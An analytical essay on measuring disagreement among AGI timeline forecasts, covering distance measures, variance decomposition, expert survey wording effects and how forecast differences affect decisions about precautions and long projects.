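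The fixed-date gap is still the best measure for a plan with a deadline, because the other measures include dates that don't affect the plan. The Wasserstein distance is better for measuring how many years later one person expects AGI than another, across their whole distributions. It should come with the split into location and spread, because "29 years apart" is misleading if both people have the same median.

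Kullback–Leibler divergence is the natural choice for measuring how strongly the actual arrival date is likely to favour one forecaster over the other. Overlap measures something similar on a scale that is easier to understand. The Cramér distance suits people who plan to grade the forecasts later. It is less sensitive to small errors in the tails than the Wasserstein distance or Kullback–Leibler divergence.

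Any distance in years also needs a rule for "never". Ruth gives "never" 5% and Karl gives it 10%. Up to the end of 2104, the area between their cumulative curves is 11.4 years. After that, the curves stay five percentage points apart, so the area grows by five years per century without limit, reaching 56 years by the end of 3004. The Cramér distance also grows without limit, but by only a quarter of a year per century.

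One solution is to assume that the milestone arrives, which puts Ruth and Karl 9 years apart. That figure leaves out their disagreement about whether the milestone will arrive at all, so their 5-point difference on "never" should be reported with it. The other solution is to choose a cut-off year and state it.

Overlap and Kullback–Leibler divergence avoid this problem by treating "never" as one more possible outcome. However, the divergence becomes infinite if a forecaster gives "never" some probability and the rival gives it none, even if the rival just forgot to mention it.

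Economists have a milder version of the same problem, because the lowest and highest ranges in their surveys are open-ended. The answers always limited the forecaster's median, but in 363 of the 3,173 forecasts that Engelberg and colleagues studied, they put no limit on how high or low the mean might be. Cumings-Menon and colleagues assumed that the open ranges were as wide as the others, and other researchers make them twice as wide. Such guesses matter little when few forecasters put much probability in the open ranges. But in the three-forecaster model, Erdil gives 26% to dates after 2100, so a similar guess about AGI could change the answer by decades.

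## How much of the spread is disagreement between people, and how much is doubt within each?

Overlap and the other distances compare forecasters two at a time. Averaging Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's 2023 curves, as Ord suggests, gives a single distribution with an 80% interval of 2 to 76 years in the three-forecaster model. That width reflects both disagreement between the three and each one's own doubt. Working out which expert to trust would narrow the interval a lot if most of the width came from disagreement, but if most of it came from the experts' own doubts, even the best of them couldn't give a precise date.

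### The law of total variance

A distribution's variance is the average squared distance from its mean. To draw a date from the pooled distribution, pick a forecaster at random and then draw a date T from that person's own distribution. Forecaster i has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and μ is the average of all the forecasters' means. The distance from T to μ splits into two steps:

T − μ = (T − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − μ)

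Squaring the right-hand side gives (T − μᵢ)², (μᵢ − μ)² and a cross term, 2(T − μᵢ)(μᵢ − μ). Now average over forecaster i's distribution. The first square becomes σᵢ², the second doesn't change, and the cross term disappears because T is equal to μᵢ on average. Averaging again over all the forecasters gives the law of total variance:

total variance = average of σᵢ² + average of (μᵢ − μ)²

The average of σᵢ² measures uncertainty within each person, and the average of (μᵢ − μ)² measures disagreement between people. The pooled variance is the sum of the two, and disagreement can't be negative, so the pooled variance is never smaller than the average of the forecasters' own variances. This is Ord's point about disagreeing experts, stated mathematically.

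Suppose one forecaster gives equal chances to 2030 and 2040, and another gives equal chances to 2040 and 2050. Their means are 2035 and 2045. Every date is five years from its forecaster's mean, so the within-person variance is 25. Both means are five years from the pooled mean of 2040, so the between-person variance is also 25. The total variance is 50, half from disagreement between the forecasters and half from doubt within each. The shares must be calculated from variances because standard deviations don't add. Each source has a standard deviation of 5 years, but the pooled standard deviation is 7.1 years, not 10.

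### One model, several answers

In the three-forecaster model, the mean waits are 6.6 years for Kokotajlo, 21.4 for Cotra and 65.9 for Erdil. Each mean is longer than that forecaster's median because the distributions have long tails. The variance of the three means is 636 squared years, while the average of the forecasters' own variances is 2,779, so disagreement between forecasters makes up only 19% of the total variance.

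Most of the rest comes from Erdil's uncertainty about his own forecast, which contributes 73% of the total variance, while Kokotajlo's contributes less than 1%. Variance squares each date's distance from the mean, so it gives enormous weight to the possibility that AGI takes two or three centuries, and Erdil is the only one of the three who takes that possibility very seriously.

On a logarithmic scale, each forecaster's variance is set to 1 and the variance of the three central estimates is 0.88, so disagreement between forecasters accounts for 47% of the total variance of 1.88.

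The split is different again for a yes-or-no question. If someone thinks an event has probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero if the person is certain. For arrival by late 2035, the model's three probabilities are 86%, 47% and 11%, with an average of 48%. The total variance is 0.250. The average of the three personal variances, 0.156, is doubt within each person, and the remaining 0.094, or 38% of the total, is disagreement between them.

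| What the three forecast | Doubt within each person | Disagreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in years | 81% | 19% |
| Wait in years, counting every date after November 2100 as 2100 | 60% | 40% |
| Logarithm of the wait | 53% | 47% |
| Arrival by late 2030, yes or no | 65% | 35% |
| Arrival by late 2035, yes or no | 62% | 38% |
| Arrival by late 2050, yes or no | 68% | 32% |
| Arrival by late 2100, yes or no | 86% | 14% |

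The 19% is the least reliable figure in the table. Counting all dates after 2100 as 2100 doubles it, and giving Erdil the wider spread of 1.5 cuts it to 6%. That wider spread also lowers the logarithmic share from 47% to 38% and the share for 2035 from 38% to 29%. Giving "never" some probability is a problem here, as it is for distances in years, because only the yes-or-no rows and the row with the cut-off still work for a forecaster who does so.

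In every row, doubt within each person accounts for more of the variance than disagreement between people, but the disagreement can still be large. Kokotajlo and Erdil are 75 percentage points apart on arrival by 2035, yet disagreement accounts for only 38% of the variance. This is partly because Cotra sits between them, with a probability near 50%. Without her, disagreement would account for 56%.

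Krüger shows that the same kind of split works for any proper scoring rule, which is a way of grading forecasts that gives people no reason to misstate their beliefs. The uncertainty of the pooled forecast equals the average uncertainty of its members plus their average divergence from the pool. With squared error, this is the law of total variance. The continuous ranked probability score, which measures uncertainty by adding up the variance of whether AGI has arrived by each possible date, gives a disagreement share of 20% in the three-forecaster model. The logarithmic score doesn't give a sensible percentage, because its measure of uncertainty can be negative.

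For the continuous ranked probability score and others in the same family, the disagreement term is exactly how much better the pooled forecast will score than its average member, whatever date the milestone arrives. In the model that advantage is 4.0 years, compared with 20.3 years for the pool's total uncertainty.

### Half and half on the expert panel

The best-known measurement is in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts and uncertainty within each expert for 49%. These figures are averages over the questions that let experts express uncertainty about a quantity in the panel's first three surveys. At least one of those surveys was completed by 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

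The questions covered quantities such as the share of American work hours that generative AI assists, scores on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, private investment in AI, driverless taxi rides and sales of drugs that AI helped discover. For each quantity, the experts estimated the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each expert's three numbers, using a beta distribution for quantities with both a minimum and a maximum and a gamma distribution for those with only one limit. They then averaged the curves, weighting them so that the sample resembled the experts they had set out to recruit, and applied the law of total variance.

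For work hours in 2030, 53% of the pooled distribution's variance came from within-person uncertainty. The split is so even because two ranges in the raw answers nearly match. The middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30% of hours, and the median expert's own lower and upper values were 9% and 28%. The pooled distribution's middle half was wider than either range, at 7.3% to 34.6%.

The even split is an average, and the split varies by question and date. Disagreement accounted for 59% of the variance in forecasts of AI-discovered drug sales for 2030 and 52% for 2040. For driverless taxis, its share was 47% for both 2027 and 2030. For work hours, its share rose from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030, while the standard deviation of the pooled forecast rose from 5.7 to 22 percentage points.

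The method also requires a guess about the tails, since the experts didn't say how their beliefs were spread below their 25% value or above their 75% value. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the results might be less reliable there. The guess matters less for a share of work hours, which can't exceed 100%, than it would for an arrival date, which might be centuries away.

None of those three surveys asked for the date of AGI, so "half and half" is not a finding about AGI timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the panel's 2026 AGI dates doesn't include such a split.

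A mistake that all the experts share adds nothing to the disagreement between them or the doubt within each, so dividing up their variance can't reveal it beforehand. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. According to Todd's review of past forecasts, models had reached 94% by September 2026, so most of the panel's median forecasts were too low.

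### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Economists can disagree about growth in 2050 because they expect different AI progress, or because they expect the same progress to have different effects. In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that they disagree mainly about AI progress. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tested this by asking people for forecasts with and without an assumption about AI progress.

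The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It took participants about eight hours on average. It described three possible states of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all programming jobs of up to five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Participants gave each scenario a probability, then forecast growth, employment, incomes and inequality for 2030 and 2050.

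The researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios for the variance calculation. They needed each person's uncertainty as well as a central estimate, but had asked about uncertainty only overall and in the rapid scenario, so they calculated the combined scenario's figures from those answers. They split the variance first by scenario and then by person.

The study's appendix illustrates this with an invented example. Forecaster A gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. Both are fairly sure of their growth forecasts for each scenario.

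In this example, the difference between scenarios accounts for 89% of the variance. Only 11 of those 89 points come from disagreement over how likely the rapid scenario is. The other 78 come from A's and B's own doubt about which scenario will happen. Variance within the scenarios adds 8 points of personal doubt and 3 of disagreement.

The real forecasts looked nothing like this. Here are the shares for the AI experts.

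| Forecast | Personal doubt within scenarios | Disagreement within scenarios | Difference between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 79.7% | 14.3% | 6.0% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 65.1% | 31.1% | 3.7% |
| Labour-force participation, 2030 | 83.0% | 15.5% | 1.5% |
| Labour-force participation, 2050 | 34.0% | 61.7% | 4.3% |

About 80% of the variance in forecasts of economic growth in 2030 comes from doubt that each person would still have after learning which scenario had happened. Another 14% comes from disagreement about what growth would be within a given scenario. The remaining 6% comes from differences between scenarios. Half a percentage point of that is disagreement about how likely each scenario is, and the rest is each person's own doubt about which one will occur. Karger and colleagues conclude, contrary to Cunningham, that experts disagree mainly about what capable AI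 will do to the economy.

Labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, has by far the largest share of disagreement for 2050, at 62%. This is partly because, measured in standard deviations, disagreement within scenarios rises from 1.6 percentage points for 2030 to 5.4 for 2050, while personal doubt within scenarios rises only from 3.6 points to 4.0. The AI experts were on average nearly as sure about participation 25 years ahead as five years ahead, even though their answers were much further apart. It is hard to see how all of them could be justified in being so confident. Superforecasters had about the same personal doubt for 2050, 4.2 points, but much less disagreement, 2.5 points.

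### What the economic study can say about timelines

The result for 2030 is reasonably good evidence against Cunningham's view, at least among the people in the survey. The result for 2050 is much weaker evidence, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Someone who expects the rapid scenario's abilities to arrive in 2032 and someone who expects them in 2090 would both choose the slow or moderate scenario. If their employment forecasts for 2050 differed, the calculation would count the difference as disagreement within a scenario, even if it came entirely from their timelines. The combined slow and moderate scenario accounts for 52 of the 62 points of disagreement about participation in 2050.

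Two technical choices also affect the shares. The researchers capped growth at 10% a year so that extreme forecasts wouldn't dominate, although some AI experts expected much faster growth. The cap mostly affects people who expect AI to transform the economy. The researchers also dropped 22% of the AI experts' growth forecasts for 2030 and 24% of their participation forecasts for 2050, because the answers implied an impossible negative variance for the combined scenario or didn't fit the assumed curves.

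The closest thing to a timeline in the study is the probability of the rapid scenario by 2030. The economists' median was 10%, with a quarter of them at 6.7% or less and a quarter at 20% or more. If three economists gave exactly those figures, the highest probability would be three times the lowest, yet disagreement would account for only 3% of the variance of the yes-or-no outcome. For unlikely events, then, disagreement can be a small share of the variance and still matter a great deal to someone preparing for them.

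### Many people's medians and one person's beliefs

The two sources of spread are easy to confuse when a survey reports only medians. In February 2026, leaders and thinkers on AI safety and other existential risks answered a survey for the Summit on Existential Security, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. Half of their median dates for AGI fell between about 2032 and 2037.

In the comments on the results, one reader argued that the survey made AI timelines look less varied than they are. He cited the 80% intervals for superintelligence that Kokotajlo and Lifland had published that January, which ran from 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and from 2028 to 2165 for Lifland. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that the comparison mixed up one person's beliefs with many people's medians.

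Shlegeris was right, because the members of a group could all give the same month in 2034 as their median while each thought the date might be off by a century. The narrow range of medians shows that the leaders had similar central estimates, but it doesn't show how sure any of them was.

The survey also asked each person for the date by which they gave AGI a 25% chance, which allows a rough estimate of the doubt within each person. Half of those dates fell between about 2028 and 2032. If the respondents' distributions are roughly lognormal, a typical one has a median wait of about 8.5 years and a log-scale spread of about 1.15. The middle half of that distribution would run from the start of 2030 to late 2044, almost 15 years, compared with five years for the middle half of the group's medians. On the log scale, disagreement between people would account for only about an eighth of the total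 variance. That share could easily be a fifth, because the calculation uses dates that the commenter read off a graph and guesses each person's late tail from the early half of their distribution.

The commenter accepted the correction and made a fairer comparison, between the leaders' medians and those in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Half of the researchers' median dates for full automation of human tasks or occupations fell between around 2045 and some time after 2120. Full automation is a more demanding milestone than AGI, which may explain why the dates are later, but probably not why they are so much more scattered. He thought the main reason was that the 2023 survey covered authors from leading AI conferences, while the survey of leaders covered a fairly small community whose members know one another's arguments.

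If each of those researchers had a log-scale spread of 1, disagreement between them would account for at least 55% of the variance in their forecasts. The estimate for the safety leaders was about an eighth, so the share depends heavily on who is in the sample.

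## How much of the disagreement comes from the way the question is asked?

In the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the organisers gave different versions of the question to randomly chosen groups, and one change of wording moved the median date by 69 years.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The survey went to about 20,000 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Of the respondents, 1,714 forecast when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 forecast when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions excluded work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047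 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date forecast for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, or only slightly later if combining tasks into a job is itself hard.

The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is nearly twice the 36 years between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's medians a month later, and those two were forecasting the same milestone. If one newspaper reported 2047 and another reported 2116, readers would think the forecasts came from rival camps. The gap is less extreme as a ratio, since the longer wait (93 years) was almost 4 times the shorter one (24 years), compared with 10 times for Kokotajlo and Erdil.

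Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Before the occupations group gave a date for full automation, they forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate may well choose a later date. Only the tasks group read an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but respondents would have to expect a great deal of disruption for that to explain a gap of 69 years. The gap also appeared in the 2016 edition of the survey, at 75 years, and in the 2022 edition, at 104 years.

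Both groups read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so a deployment requirement does not explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) misreads the question when it says the occupations milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and the results were "coming soon" as of October 2025. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 edition as the latest large survey of experts.

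### Choosing a year or choosing a probability

The organisers also varied the form of the question. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of arrival to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of arrival within three fixed periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for the tasks question.

Answers to both forms of the question are points on the same cumulative curve, so a forecaster with a settled distribution should give matching answers. For example, someone who answers "20 years" when asked how long it will take for the chance of AGI to reach 50% should also answer "50%" when asked for the chance of AGI within 20 years.

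For all tasks, the combined median was 17 years among respondents who chose years and 34 years among those who chose probabilities. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the survey for AI Impacts in 2024, published the raw answers, and the typical ones also differ by a factor of two.

| Version of the question | Median respondent's wait for a 10% chance | Median respondent's wait for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
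| All tasks, choosing years | 5 years | 20 years |
| All tasks, choosing probabilities | 10 years | 40 years |
| All occupations, choosing years | 40 years | 70 years |
| All occupations, choosing probabilities | 50 years | more than 50 years |

The time until a 10% chance is ten times as long in the bottom row as in the top row, even though the four groups were random samples of the same population.

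The effect also appears for ordinary jobs. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median probability that retail sales would be automated by 2043 was 50%. Among those who gave years, about 85% expected the probability to reach 50% by 2043.

The survey also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same average speed, the median field would reach that level in 19 years. This indirect forecast is close to the direct answer for tasks but far from the one for occupations.

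### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gave three answers, which Grace and colleagues had to turn into a full distribution. They then combined these distributions to produce a date such as 2047.

A hypothetical respondent gives the three median answers for tasks, which are a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The researchers fit a gamma distribution to these answers. This is a skewed curve with two adjustable numbers, shape and scale, which they choose to minimize the squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's. With a shape of 1.6 and a scale of 15.6 years, the curve fits well, giving 9%, 50% and 89% at the three dates.

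A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, though, so it can't match every set of three answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which raised the odds several hundredfold. Adamczewski estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He replaced the gamma distributions with his own proprietary curves, which pass through all three points. The combined forecast hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

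Grace and colleagues combined the curves into a pooled distribution by averaging all respondents' probabilities for each year. Adamczewski took the median of those probabilities instead, which made a large difference.

In the three-forecaster model, the probabilities by late 2030 are 71%, 27% and 4%, so the average is 34% and the median is 27%. By late 2050 they are 97%, 77% and 35%, with an average of 70% and a median of 77%. The median curve starts below the average and ends above it, so it rises over a shorter period. With only three forecasters, the median is the middle forecaster's curve, here Cotra's, and it wouldn't change if Kokotajlo and Erdil moved further apart. Adamczewski found the same crossing pattern in all six survey questions he compared.

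Other ways of combining the answers were worse. Averaging the years doesn't work because a few respondents gave extremely late dates. For all occupations, the average answer for a 50% chance was about 784,000 years. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives more weight to a forecaster who says 0.1% instead of 1%, but it fails if anyone says 0% or 100%, as many did.

Adamczewski also combined the tasks and occupations answers with equal weight, because he considered them two wordings of one question. He worried that readers would otherwise choose the date they preferred. Of the first 20 papers he found citing the survey, seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the tasks date, and one gave both.

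| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, gamma curves, average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, gamma curves, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, flexible curves, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The middle row is Adamczewski's own run of the original method, which is why its median is six years earlier than the published 2116.

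Adamczewski summarizes the experts' view as a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The 80% date is earlier than both dates above it in the table, even though his sample mixes the two groups. This results from using the median, not from the wording, because averaging the two groups would give a date between theirs. He has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and says he chose it because it conveniently gives the same curve whether you combine probabilities or years.

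Readers could therefore mistake the range from 20% to 80% for the range of expert opinion. For 2048, a quarter of the experts gave a probability below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25% to 100%. The gap of about 59 points for 2048 is almost as large as the 62-point gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil for 2050 in the three-forecaster model. Adamczewski was much more confident about showing this range than about his choice of the median.

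The survey's published graphs showed a narrow band around the average curve, but that band measures how precisely the sample estimates the average. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. On the question about occupations, many respondents gave a probability near 0 for 2100 and many others gave one near 1, so an average between the two is close to few respondents' answers.

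### How much of that spread is wording?

Adamczewski notes that part of the range exists only because he combined different versions of the question. He says purists might call the experts' opinion unstable rather than say the experts disagree.

The raw answers give a rough estimate of how much the wording contributes to the disagreement. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the average chance within 20 years was 34.7% for those asked about all tasks and 12.3% for those asked about all occupations. Within the tasks group, 15% answered 4% or less and 15% answered 75% or more. Answers in the occupations group were less spread out, with half at 2% or less and 15% at 30% or more.

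If the two groups have equal weight, the difference between their averages adds 125 squared percentage points to the variance. Given how scattered the answers were, the variance within the groups must average at least 250. So asking about occupations instead of tasks accounts for at most a third of the variance in these answers.

The result is similar for dates. If respondents' answers are roughly lognormal, the wording accounts for about 27% of the variance in their 50% dates on a logarithmic scale. So at least in this survey, most of the disagreement is among people who read the same wording, even though changing the wording moved the median date by decades.

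### A share of the panel, reported as a probability

Wording can also hide disagreement, as a dispute over the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel showed. In 2025 the panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at that time as "best matching the general level of AI progress". The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

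Two critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a probability p, expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and expects a share b to choose it anyway if it doesn't. Then

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

The answer equals the probability a forecaster gives rapid progress, for every forecaster, only if the panel is unanimous and always right. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 75% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. That panelist should answer 23%. A panelist who gives it a 5% chance and expects shares of 80% and 20% should also answer 23%, even though the first panelist thinks rapid progress is four times as likely.

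The best answer also depends on how the organisers score it. The panel uses squared error, which rewards giving the expected share. If it used absolute error, the panelist who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should answer 10%, the share expected in the more likely case.

Election forecasters have the same difficulty. Barnfield and co-authors point out that converting a predicted vote share into a chance of winning requires knowing how uncertain the prediction is. A candidate predicted to get 55% of a two-way vote has an 89% chance of winning if the prediction's standard deviation is 4 points, but only a 60% chance if it is 20 points.

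The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, accepted the objection. By early December 2025 it had changed its report and public summary to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But nobody knows how the panelists understood the question. One admitted to misreading it, and a footnote in the original report described yet another question: how likely "rapid" was to be the panel's most common choice. The people who wrote the report may therefore have been confused too.

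The institute still defended asking about the panel's future judgement, because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, while a forecast of the panel's votes can at least be scored. Ezra Karger, who helps run the panel, added that the question separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from what that panelist expects others to say. He also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. One of the critics agreed that the rest of the report was still valid, but wanted the panel to ask directly for the probability of each scenario and to add questions it could score. That design seems better because it would show what the experts believe as well as how well they predict each other.

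The other critic also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one includes household robots that can load a dishwasher. Someone who expects much less than that must still choose "slow", and calling it slow may make faster progress seem more plausible. This critic gave AI much less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of reaching the slow scenario by the end of 2030. One of the report's authors said some panelists thought AI had already reached it. The author replied that "best matching" was meant to cover progress outside the scenarios' range, and that other questions explored the extremes. But someone who forecasts that most of the panel will choose "slow" could still expect either almost no progress or quite a lot.

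A direct question might have produced a lower figure. In the survey of economic forecasts by Karger and colleagues, AI experts gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 16%, and economists gave it 14%. The 23% came from different people, so the wording may not explain the difference. The panel's 2026 question about AGI is harder to misread because it asks for a probability instead of a share of votes.

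### Answers that wobble

Two respondents who read the same question can also give different answers without disagreeing. If someone would write "20 years" on Monday and "30 years" on Thursday, some of the difference between that person's answer and everyone else's is noise.

The 2023 survey can't show how much noise there was, because each respondent answered in only one form. The survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) came closer, by matching 49 people's answers with those they had given three years earlier in the 2016 edition. But people can learn a lot in three years, so a changed answer might reflect a real change of mind rather than noise. A better test would repeat the question after a few weeks.

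The 2023 respondents' 50% dates for all tasks had a log-scale variance of about 0.9. If noise typically shifted each answer by a factor of 1.5, it would account for 18% of that variance, and if it typically shifted them by a factor of 2, more than half. Noise would also inflate the half of the variation that Murphy and colleagues attribute to disagreement between experts.

Very small probabilities may be especially sensitive to how the question is asked. AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses an earlier study in which people's estimates of the probability of human extinction fell by a factor of nearly a million when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that such an extreme result would hold up widely, and points out that only one study has found it. If even a much weaker effect applies to AGI, though, a forecaster's "1% by 2030"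 is an unreliable basis for calculating an odds ratio.

### Comparisons that survive

Sarma and colleagues conclude that different definitions of AGI cause some of the disagreement, but that much of it would remain if everyone used the same definition. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different views. The 2023 dialogue supports this, because Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil disagreed even though they were all forecasting the same milestone.

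Comparisons over time are also fairly reliable if the wording stays the same. The combined forecast for all tasks moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023. Even the 2023 respondents who gave probabilities, the form of the question that produces later dates, had a median wait of 34 years, compared with 37 years for both forms together in 2022. Comparisons between groups within a survey are reliable for the same reason. In all three published editions, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to master all tasks significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

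Public surveys can use the same approach. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. That is strong evidence of a real difference, but the percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. Suppose that people say they "expect" a discovery if they think it more likely than not, and that the probabilities within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points. Average probabilities of 46% and 70%, which are 24 points apart, would then produce the 52-point gap in the survey.

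The same survey shows that an identically worded question can mean different things to different people. Over half of the Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. A programmer and a nurse who agreed completely about AI could give different answers, because each is predicting how much of a different job AI will be able to do.

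Matching dates can be just as misleading. AI researchers in 2023 and the panel's superforecasters in 2026 both had a median of 2047. The researchers were forecasting machines that can do every task, including physical ones, while the superforecasters gave a conditional median for a milestone limited to non-physical work. Using the researchers' answer to the occupations question instead would have put the two groups 69 years apart.

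## When does the disagreement change what someone should do?

Someone deciding whether to take a precaution against AGI rarely needs to know the year it will arrive. What matters is whether it is likely enough by some date to justify the cost. If a precaution costs C and would avert a loss of L should AGI arrive by that date, it is worth taking when

probability of AGI by that date > C / L

Two forecasters who agree about C and L will act differently only if this threshold lies between their probabilities. In the three-forecaster model, the chance of AGI by late 2035 is 86% for Kokotajlo, 47% for Cotra and 11% for Erdil. The table shows the net benefit each would expect from a hypothetical precaution that prevents $100 billion of damage if AGI arrives by then.

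| Cost of the precaution | Threshold | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 5% | +$81 billion | +$42 billion | +$6 billion |
| $50 billion | 50% | +$36 billion | –$3 billion | –$39 billion |
| $90 billion | 90% | –$4 billion | –$43 billion | –$79 billion |

All three would pay $5 billion and none would pay $90 billion. At $50 billion, Kokotajlo would pay and the other two would not, but Cotra is so close to indifferent that she would have little reason to argue with him.

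Kokotajlo puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at 86%, and Erdil puts it at 11%. If the thresholds at which precautions become worthwhile were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two would disagree about 75% of precautions. Many real proposals have much lower thresholds than that spread implies. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney estimates that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, would need about $84 million a year to do its job properly, or $756 million over the nine years to the end of 2035. On Erdil's forecast, the spending would pay for itself if the centre would avert about $7 billion of damage should AGI arrive by then. On Kokotajlo's, it would have to avert about $0.9 billion. Anyone who expects it to prevent $10 billion of damage should therefore support the funding on either forecast.

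L is the loss that the precaution would avert, and people can disagree about that more than they do about dates. If the $5 billion precaution has only a one-in-ten chance of working, its threshold rises from 5% to 50%, and the three forecasters no longer agree on whether to take it.

The rule also leaves out the option of waiting a year and deciding then. Ord argues in the Forethought essay that waiting won't help much, because the uncertainty will probably last until AI is already transforming the world, when only blunt, hurried responses will be left. He also expects some ministers to hear that experts are unsure and pick whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who is told that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as before because the experts find it credible that it won't erupt.

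### Projects that may finish too late

Some projects are worth nothing unless they finish before AGI arrives. The expected value of such a project falls in proportion to the probability that AGI comes first. The table shows how much of that value remains in the model.

| Project finishes in late | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 29% | 73% | 96% |
| 2035 | 14% | 53% | 89% |
| 2050 | 3% | 23% | 65% |

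Removing the years that have already passed from these 2023 curves raises Kokotajlo's figure for 2035 to 22% and Cotra's to 57%.

Whether to start a project also depends on the alternatives. Someone choosing between a project that brings its benefits at once and one that ends in 2035 should choose the longer one if it would be more than 1/p times as good, where p is the probability that AGI hasn't arrived by 2035. That threshold is about 7 times as good on Kokotajlo's forecast, 1.9 times on Cotra's and 1.1 times on Erdil's. If the longer project would be ten times as good, all three should choose it, even though Kokotajlo thinks it would probably finish too late.

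Ord applied this reasoning to whether he should write another book after *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk. He had thought there wasn't time, because a book takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and have an effect. But he gave transformative AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a new book would keep 80% of its expected value and would need to be only 1.25 times as good as his best quick alternative. Under Kokotajlo's distribution at the start of 2026, the book would keep about half its expected value, so it would need to be about twice as good. The two forecasts would therefore lead to different decisions only if the book was between 1.25 and 2 times as good as the alternative.

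Ord adds that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. His estimate also accounts for AI safety being more neglected now than it will be later, which he thinks sometimes reduces the value of a long project by more than the risk of finishing late does.

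Treating AGI as a hard deadline exaggerates the differences between forecasters. If a project finished after AGI kept a third of its value, the 2035 figures would become 43%, 69% and 92%. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's valuations would then differ by a factor of about two instead of six.

The disagreement matters much more for projects that take decades. By 2050, the survival figures in the table differ by a factor of more than twenty. A supporter of research into human genetic enhancement, which would take at least a generation to have much effect, complained that funders had turned the work down because they expected AGI too soon for it to matter. He pointed out that it matters greatly whether the chance of AGI within 20 years is 90% or 40%. A 90% chance leaves 10% of the work's value and a 40% chance leaves 60%, a sixfold difference that is large enough to reverse many decisions.

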